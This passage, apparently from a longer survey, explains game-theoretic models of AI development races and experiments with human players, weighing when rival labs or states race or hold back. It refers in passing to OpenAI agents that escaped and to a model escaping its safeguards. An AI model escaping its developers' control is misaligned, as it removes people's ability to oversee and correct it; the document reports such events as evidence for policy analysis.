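In the original model, every developer is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers in networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbors. Little changed when everyone had four neighbors. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe work became less common in the near-finish dilemma zone, though it didn't disappear.

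The best-connected developers tended to be safe in short races, and others copied them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the short race, doing this to a small number of developers greatly reduced unsafe work. In the long race, one permanently safe developer among 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where risk-taking would have earned more.

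This suggests that a regulator could start with the most influential developers. But these developers have more influence partly because they add up their earnings from many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappeared. All the developers also gain the same speed from cutting corners, so the study doesn't show what happens when one developer is far more capable than the rest.

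It is a strong assumption that the leading AI companies copy each other, since they are few and may run the decisive race only once. If each instead chooses its best reply to the others, the dilemma can be easier to escape. At a risk of 70 percent and s = 1.5, a safe developer facing another safe developer would earn 45 instead of 50 if it switched to unsafe work. Two developers that trusted each other could therefore stay safe, though copying would still favor unsafe work in a mixed population.

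The speed advantage is also unlikely to stay fixed. In the earlier example of a project with three months of testing, faster AI research raised s from about 1.19 to 1.3. In the model, that raises the threshold at which safety is better for all from 16 to 23 percent, so the innovation zone grows. Han and colleagues point out that unsafe work could lengthen the race once people discover it. A developer that loses the public's trust might need more steps to finish, which would offset some of its speed.

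## A race under a shared risk of disaster: when rivals hold back

A disaster that would ruin every AI company gives rivals a reason to slow down together, even if each cares only about its own profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask how large the danger must be before two companies hold back without a law or contract requiring it. Unlike the developers in the evolutionary models, who copied whoever earned the most, these companies look ahead and each chooses its best reply to the other.

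### A safety threshold that keeps rising

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is its total progress so far. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that carries no risk. Safety research raises this threshold at a steady speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and which the firms can't affect.

No disaster can happen while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a firm that is behind adds no risk.

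This race has no finishing line. Each firm earns profits throughout, and they depend on its own capability, A, and its rival's, B:

*profit = exp(αA − βB)*

Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

For example, suppose a firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year if it races and shrink by 10 percent a year if its rival races. Safety research moves at half speed, the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9 percent a year. These rates have the same proportions as those in an example in the paper, but in that example the hazard rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

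If both firms race from the threshold, their profits grow by 10 percent a year but could end at any time. If both *pace*, moving at half speed along the threshold, their profits grow by only 5 percent a year but are safe. Measured in years of current profit, the two choices are worth:

*both pace: 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00*

*both race: 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45*

### Racing and pacing

The *racing strategy* is to always go at full speed. The *pacing strategy* depends on where the firms are. If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it, which is harmless. Once there, they move at the speed of safety research. If they are level and slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety research catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader either lets it catch up or first races a little further.

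Firms can soon get so far above the threshold that pausing is no longer worthwhile for them. A pause leaves them with the systems they have already built, so the 9 percent hazard continues until safety research catches up. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if catching up takes less than about 15 months. Two level firms that have raced past the threshold for longer than that would both rather keep racing, even if they could sign a binding agreement to stop. They count only their own profits, though, and the public might well want them to wait.

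### Low, intermediate and high hazard

Suppose both firms are pacing and A starts to race. B sees this at once and races too, so A never gets ahead. A's payoff falls from 4.00 under joint pacing to 3.45 under joint racing. This removes the temptation to go fast that A had in the earlier two-developer example, where B would stay on the safe path.

Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. Racing adds five percentage points to the growth of both firms' profits, so the hazard must be at least 5 percent a year. In general, the condition is

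*hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

If the hazard rises with the leader's distance from the threshold, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same. When the hazard is too low to meet this condition, the firms can't keep pacing. A firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, because the rival can't go any faster and the racing firm does better if the rival slows down.

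Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace, because racing can also be an equilibrium. Suppose A is on the threshold and B is one year of full-speed progress behind. If A slows to half speed, B catches up in two years. A's slowdown is worth 3.70 years of profit if B then paces too, but only 3.40 if B keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45 to A, so A slows down only if it expects B to pace too. If the firms were level, slowing alone would benefit A even less, because B's capability would determine the hazard.

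A leader might still slow down while its rival races if the danger were large enough. It would give up ten percentage points of growth, because its rival would no longer be slowing down with it. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium when

*hazard > (1 − g)α*

which is 10 percent a year in the example. The table gives the value of each choice at three levels of hazard. The fourth column assumes that the leader is so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

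| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | 3.33 | Racing |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | 3.33 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | 3.33 | Pacing |

In the middle row, the firms are in a stag hunt, and both prefer the equilibrium that depends on mutual trust. In the last row, each firm knows that its rival would slow down if it were ahead, so neither can expect the other to always race.

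Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed, pacing would reduce growth by less, and the two cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. At a hazard of 9 percent, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. In the two-developer example, by contrast, a slightly shorter safety path changed nothing.

### Progress that rivals can't see

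B can respond at once only if it can see what A is doing. AI companies often use new models internally before they release them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a delay, L, before a rival learns of each advance.

During the delay, A races at full speed while B unknowingly keeps to half speed. B races too when it finds out, but A is already at full speed as well, so B never makes up the lost ground. For every year of delay, A gains a permanent lead of half a year. In the example, racing in secret is worth about

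*4.17 − 0.72 × exp(−0.24L)*

With no delay, this is 3.45, the value of joint racing. It reaches 4.00, the value of pacing, when the delay is about six years. The firms can tolerate this long a delay only because the hazard is close to the upper cutoff. At a hazard of 6 percent a year, they would pace only if the delay were at most about ten and a half months, and at 5.5 percent, five months. So when progress is hidden, pacing may not be an equilibrium even though both firms would earn more from it. At a hazard of 10 percent or more, a firm wouldn't gain by racing secretly even if its rival never found out.

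A company could therefore gain by letting outsiders see its internal progress. The paper suggests embedding an evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models. The evaluator could report how capable an internal model was without revealing how to build it.

This version of the model assumes that an AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it, which was not true of OpenAI's escaped agents. If internal systems are dangerous too, racing in secret is less tempting, because it brings the danger sooner but not the profits.

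Firms may also need to know when a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why a pause is hard to coordinate even when each firm would stop if its rival did. In their model, a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes from building stronger systems, not from using existing ones, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, both eventually stop, but later than a firm without competition would. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never started would stop when the total chance of disaster reached 44 percent, while two competing firms might continue until it reached 78 percent.

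If a rival is slow to learn that a firm has stopped, that firm falls behind while the rival keeps racing and the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Even a firm that would like to stop may keep going because it suspects that its rival never will. Fudenberg and Koh study this suspicion in a case where each firm would rather stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop or race, and with high trust, they almost certainly stop.

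Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, this can remove the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though even faster detection restores it.

### The contest and the danger to others

A company may race because it wants the prize or because it ignores part of the danger its speed creates for others. Gan separates these two reasons in a model of three labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its computing power for capability research, which stays fixed throughout the race. It puts 5 percent into safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain.

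Delay gives safety research time to accumulate. In the main scenario, each additional year removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later stage. But a slower race also exposes the labs to dangerous systems for longer, so a month of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the total hazard enough.

If the three labs decided together, another month would cost them only the 0.25 percent by which they discount later profits. A lab that decides alone also loses some of its chance of winning, which is worth another 2.5 percent a month. And by slowing alone it removes only a third as much hazard as all three would together, while ignoring what this is worth to its two rivals. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by every lab would reduce the total hazard by at least

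*3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percentage points*

The labs would be willing to slow down together for a reduction of just 0.25 points. Of the eight-point difference, 7.5 points come from the contest and 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others.

The next table compares the race with several policies.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
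| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| One lab slows to the common pace | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 20 months for rivals | 57% |
| Common limit, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Labs publish every capability finding at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common limit of 0.06 percent would nearly halt capability research at first, but the amount allowed would grow because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, the labs would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what racing labs initially use for capability research. If chip production slowed along with AI research, the same limit would delay AI for much longer.

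These results describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses them "for the sake of example". The labs' racing speed is also an input, so the model is not evidence that real labs would race this fast.

Which reason for speed matters more also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race is. In the main scenario, Gan attributes 65 percent of the extra risk to the contest, averaged over both orders of calculation. That share falls to 44 percent if a full-speed race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain than in the main scenario, and would involve a very long delay.

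### Safety rules, lone restraint and openness

Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if the labs didn't respond by racing faster. Because safety research makes each month less dangerous, they move computing power from their customers to capabilities. Adding a common speed limit to this requirement lowers the risk to 4.1 percent.

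Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still reduce the danger if they prompted companies to do more or better safety research. If audits made this research more productive, the companies would race faster, which would cancel roughly 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. Audits might also help rivals trust each other by showing how far each company had got, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

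A lab that slows to the common pace on its own lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common limit would achieve. Most of this drop comes from the lab no longer adding much danger. Even if its rivals had kept up their original speed, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent. The model assumes that each lab contributes a third of the hazard, so one lab can remove a large part of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down while level with its rival doesn't reduce the hazard at all.

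Openness works as well as the common limit because no lab can get ahead if its rivals learn of every discovery immediately. Each lab also faces the full danger of its own research, because that research speeds up all three labs. In practice, openness would work less well, because any delay before publication gives the discoverer a head start and labs could keep some of their research private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use what the labs published. It also leaves out people who might use published methods to do harm, because the catastrophe in the model comes from an AI that its developers can't control.

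A narrower version might be more practical. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that secretly used this computing power for capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly need to check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding whether it counts as safety research. But companies might avoid testing safety methods on their best models if they had to reveal how those models work.

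The same group points out that any constant limit on research adds most of the extra time early, when AI is still fairly weak, although time would be more valuable later. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed race falls in the last three months. A rule that slowed labs mainly near the end might therefore achieve the same safety with less delay. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit each company's risk directly, for example to 1 percent a month, but this would require assessors who could measure the risk accurately and resist pressure from the companies.

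### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, concludes that even an enormous shared danger won't slow a race. Two players are ready to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, V. The AGI is safe with probability π. Otherwise, each player loses D, whichever of them deployed it. Deployment costs I, so the payoffs are:

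*deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, leaving only πV − I.

Suppose the prize is 50, deployment has a 60 percent chance of being safe, a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 100, and deploying lowers the deployer's payoff by 6. Deploying first then has an average payoff of 30 − 40 − 6 = −16, while letting the rival deploy has an average payoff of −40, so the player deploys even though it expects a loss. If a disaster lowers each payoff by 200 instead, the averages fall to −56 and −80, and deploying first is still better by 24.

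Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. In the example, it runs from 10 to about 77 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and from 10 to about 143 when that loss is 200. A worse disaster widens the region because more prizes are too small to justify the risk, but players still deploy for them.

A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's AGI has only a 50 percent chance of being safe, letting the rival deploy is worth −50, and the advantage of going first rises from 24 to 34. With a disaster of 200, the advantage rises to 44, so the players most afraid of a disaster can be the quickest to deploy.

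Sharing the prize would encourage the players to wait. In the example, with a disaster cost of 100, the loser would have to receive about 47 percent of the prize for both players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. Tan also proposes that a player post a deposit and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost of a disaster, or 200 in the example, which no company could pay if the disaster were global. But the formula assumes that the player loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal the player would lose it for any uncertified deployment. If the penalty were certain, 80 would have the same effect.

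### Why the papers disagree

The disaster cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous AGI. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth 0 in the example, and no player would accept −16 instead.

The three models make different assumptions about what a firm can expect from its rivals and how its own speed affects the danger.

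| | If a firm holds back | What determines the danger | What speed can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Its rival can see this and hold back too | How far the leader is above the safety threshold | Higher profits while ahead |
| Gan | Its rivals each settle on one fixed speed | The speed and safety research of every lab | Better odds of a prize |
| *Strategic Preemption* | Its rival deploys anyway | The same risk, whoever deploys | The whole prize |

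These assumptions explain why the papers disagree about voluntary agreements. In Gan's model, a pledge to keep to the common pace fails because a lab that broke it would improve its odds while the others kept to it for the rest of the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lab would gain little by breaking the pledge, because the others would speed up as soon as they noticed. Gan acknowledges that letting labs respond to each other during the race could change the results.

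They also disagree about the effect of accidents short of a global disaster. Tan expects these to fail as warnings, because the winner would still take everything. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was 9 percent a year instead of 3 would make pacing possible, though they would still have to trust each other.

Monitoring helps the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because a firm that starts racing gets ahead only gradually, which gives its rival time to respond. Tan agrees that monitoring can calm a race while deployment is far off. But a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, because it will have no chance to respond afterwards.

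A real company would rarely be certain what its rival would do. Suppose that in Tan's example the rival deploys with probability q if the player holds back, and otherwise nobody deploys. Holding back is then worth −40q, so the player deploys only if q is above 40 percent. If a disaster causes a loss of 200, that threshold rises to 70 percent. A worse disaster therefore does make the player more cautious when the rival might also hold back.

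The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. If it has eight rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, there is still a 57 percent chance that at least one will deploy. With the payoffs in the example, the company would then deploy if its loss from a disaster were 100 and hold back if the loss were 200.

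## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals that trust each other can both slow down in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Writers on AI disagree about which game the race resembles, largely because they assign different payoffs to the outcomes.

### Changing the payoffs

In the two-developer example, let p be the chance of disaster if the winner took the fast path, originally 40 percent. Let L be an extra loss that each developer suffers in a disaster, besides missing the prize. Let v be what the loser gets when its rival succeeds. This is positive if the winner's AI cures diseases for everyone and negative if the winner uses it for conquest. Developer A's average payoffs are then:

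| | B goes safe | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes safe** | 50 | (1 − p)v − pL |
| **A goes fast** | 100(1 − p) − pL | 50(1 − p) − pL |

If B goes safe, going fast pays for A only when

*p < 50/(100 + L)*

When the extra loss L is zero, the cutoff is 50 percent, so the original example was a prisoner's dilemma. The cutoff falls to 25 percent if L is 100 and to 5 percent if L is 900.

If B goes fast, A faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does, so it only has to compare v with 50. If v is below 50, A goes fast too, however terrible the disaster would be.

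| | v below 50 | v above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **p below the cutoff** | Prisoner's dilemma: fast is always better | Chicken: each does best by doing the opposite of its rival |
| **p above the cutoff** | Stag hunt: each does best by matching its rival | Harmony: safe is always better |

For example, at p = 40 percent, L = 0 and v = 60, a developer facing a fast rival gets 36 by staying safe and 30 by joining the race, so only one of the two developers races.

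In a stag hunt, the developers still need to trust each other, but they need less trust when the disaster would be worse. Suppose p is 40 percent and v is 0. If L is 100, A should go safe only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If L is 400, 17 percent is enough.

The original example gave no reward for finishing early. If the prize were worth 200 in month 10 but 100 in month 15, two fast developers would average 60 each, compared with 50 for two safe ones. Both developers would prefer to race, so they would not face a prisoner's dilemma, although the public might still want them to slow down.

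The table also assumes that a second fast developer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each fast developer independently has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, so that two together have a 64 percent chance. With L at 100 and v at 0, if B was fast, going fast too would lower A's payoff from −40 to −46. A would then choose safety whatever B did.

### The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

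Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, apply it to two countries such as the United States and China. Each country develops AI at a baseline speed or accelerates by neglecting safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a, while the other receives b. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

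*(0.5 − x)(a − b) > c*

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 0, and x is 20 percent. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains a country 30 on average, before counting the harm from the danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that harm is less than 30, and in a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game, if it is more. But if coming second means subjugation and is worth −100, accelerating gains 60, and the countries stay in a prisoner's dilemma until the harm reaches 60.

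Despite its title, the paper allows for either game. Abraham and colleagues argue that the United States and China are effectively in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

They also consider countries that keep investing until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI along the way. In the example, suppose the danger reduces the payoff by 12, leaving a net gain of 18 from accelerating. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country will stay cautious only if caution earns it at least 2 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs 18 more. Restraint is therefore harder when countries think AGI is near. Faster development usually brings in more money, so caution may earn nothing extra.

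Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival does. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can sustain restraint as long as two cautious countries are better off before AGI arrives than two accelerating ones. They must also be able to detect cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, adds accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

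### Racing against a hostile state

The strongest argument for racing is that, although AI is dangerous, losing to a hostile state would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. For comparison, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

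Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, and could even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were used. A dictator with that lead could also replace soldiers and police with obedient machines. This would remove the risk of a coup or uprising, so the regime might last forever.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing, but it gives an example of how a rational state could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, racing halves the chance of the worst outcome. It would prefer to wait only if an agreement brought the chance of China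 building superintelligence below 10 percent.

Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement could do this. American and Soviet arms control in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But a country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would therefore have the United States build a lead of about two years, use part of it for safety work, and offer China a deal once American victory was clear. He thinks a lead of only two months would leave no time for safety.

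This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader be safer. But speeding up creates a larger lead only if the rival speeds up less. If the rival speeds up equally, the gap stays the same and both have less time for safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China not starting a war to prevent an American victory, and on an American government that cares enough about safety to use its lead for it. The paper finds little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also lead to dictatorship in the United States.

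### The case that it is a stag hunt

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) replies to Aschenbrenner and to the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without firing them, whereas building an uncontrollable AGI is the same as firing it. In his view, a country that waits can't retaliate after its rival succeeds, so deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is far above 50 percent.

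In the essay's model, neither side gains or loses if both pause. Otherwise, the side that builds superintelligence either controls it and wins, or loses control and dooms both. If W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom, racing against a paused rival is better than pausing only when the probability of doom is below W/(W + D). This cutoff is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad. Above the cutoff, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does.

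In RAND's model, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when losing to the rival is worse. The essay's cutoff doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because the essay defines restraint differently. Two cautious countries in RAND's model still build AGI, and one of them comes second. In the essay, two countries that show restraint don't build it, so neither loses. An agreement to develop AI slowly may therefore leave each country afraid of losing, while an agreement to stop removes that fear for as long as both keep to it.

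Fear of losing still affects how much trust the countries need. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the probability of doom is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a country should pause when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will pause. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71 percent sure.

One reader of the essay objected that leaders may also have a personal reason to hurry, since superintelligence might stop them from dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way loses something by pausing even if nobody else races.

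Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion about the game by starting from a premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence would let one country dominate all others. If so, a racing country's rivals have reason to attack before it finishes building superintelligence. The country could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't know what was at stake, but then it would have little reason to race. It could try to hide its project, but the necessary data centers would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

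Even a fairly small threat of war can change the game. In the original two-developer example, A averaged 60 by racing against a cautious rival. If there were a 20 percent chance that the rival would respond with an attack that left both with nothing, A would average 48, less than the 50 it gets if both are cautious.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. For each country, racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They first lower joint racing to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. A country that is certain its rival will hold back now gains nothing by racing. If it has any doubt, these payoffs still favor racing, so their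 case against racing depends heavily on their further argument that deterrence and cooperation can change what the rival does.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. In the paper's model, each state either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and both states lose C in a catastrophe.

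The results depend on C, on each state's capability and on how far luck affects who wins. If the states are equally capable and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1 in the paper's formulas), there are three possibilities:

- When C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt.
- When C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races.

If luck matters twice as much, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Sharing the benefits also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser gets 30 percent of what the winner gets.

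When states are unequal, the leader may pause while its rival races, which the paper calls "Subversion". Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, and C is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The rival races, because that gives it a 38 percent chance of winning. If the two states were equally capable and C were still 2, both could pause. A large lead can make the leader more careful while giving its rival more reason to take risks, which complicates Aschenbrenner's plan.

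In the model's "moratorium", one state still wins safely when both pause, so equal states get 0.5 each on average. A state would value a real halt as much as it values the current balance of power. If that value is also 0.5, the lower cutoff stays at 1.6. If it is only 0.25, C has to be at least 3.6 before a state will keep to a halt that its rival is observing.

### Evidence on the points in dispute

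Nobody can measure the probability of disaster directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15 percent estimate partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. At a risk of 10 percent, the two-developer example becomes a stag hunt once L exceeds 400, or four times the prize. Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents show that developers can't fully control the models they have, but they are weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a much more capable system.

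Who bears the harm matters as much as its size. Human extinction would kill the executives who caused it, and most heads of leading Western AI companies have called that risk a serious concern, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. A cyberattack on other companies might do the responsible developer very little harm. The developer's L would then be close to zero, and it would face a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50 percent. A government has more to lose from harm to its own population than a company does, so two governments could be in a stag hunt while the companies they regulate are in a prisoner's dilemma.

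The evidence on whether a lead would be decisive is mixed. The current American lead over China in AI hasn't brought anything like military dominance. But Aschenbrenner's argument concerns a later period, when AI would rapidly improve itself and a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a lead would be hard to keep. They place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, and protection against the most capable states requires level five, so a rival could catch up by stealing a model. A country would also need time to manufacture weapons its AI had designed. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

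Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification than Aschenbrenner. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for a superintelligence project, because it would be distinct from civilian AI and its data centers would be visible by satellite. But leading companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers, and satellite images don't show which of the two a data center is doing. More efficient training methods will also let developers do more with smaller, less visible facilities. Outside checks may therefore work for some years but not be enough to support a permanent ban.

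*The Manhattan Trap* assigns each state a payoff of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect monitoring would not be enough unless a state could also respond to cheating.

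### When players mistake the game

Developers act on the payoffs they believe they face, so a mistake about the game can cause a race. The two-developer example with a 40 percent risk, an L of 100 and a v of 0 is a stag hunt. If B wrongly thinks it would lose only the prize in a disaster, it sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. A understands the real payoffs but then races too, because racing gets it −10 instead of −40.

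A will race even if B doesn't mistake the game for a prisoner's dilemma, as long as A thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to distrust its rival.

Too much trust is also harmful. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer that wrongly expects its rival to stay safe gets 0 instead of 30. But in the stag hunt above, needless distrust lowers both developers' payoffs from 50 to −10. A developer that considers only the danger of trusting too much will therefore race too readily.

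The United States may be making this mistake about China. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organizations linked to the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They also note that the American government has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, though one company's plan doesn't show what the government intends. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret program.

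If the United States races because it wrongly thinks China is racing, China may decide it has to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy.

Inspections can show one country what another is building, but not how dangerous the other thinks it is. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each country sees the danger, knows that the other sees it, and knows that the other knows this. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, mainly so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. Such research could also help create common knowledge. If two governments had watched the same model escape its safeguards, each would have less reason to doubt that the other feared it.

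## Experiments with people and language models

Formal models rest on assumptions about how developers choose, for example that they copy whoever earned more or work out the best reply to what others do. Experiments can test what people do when they face the same choice. According to *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, Teesside University's outline of a project that began in 2023, researchers had used experiments with paid participants to study climate risks but never the risks of AI.

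The project led to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned Han and colleagues' round-based race into an online game for two people.

### How the game works

Each player acts for a company that is competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes their company 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes it 1.5 steps. They then see each other's moves, progress, earnings and risk. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last.

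The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they are level. Players also earn points in every round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

An unsafe move earns 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the rival does, and it also moves the player half a step further. At the end, only a player who has won or tied may suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who played unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of a setback.

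Over a race of average length, two players who never change their approach can therefore expect:

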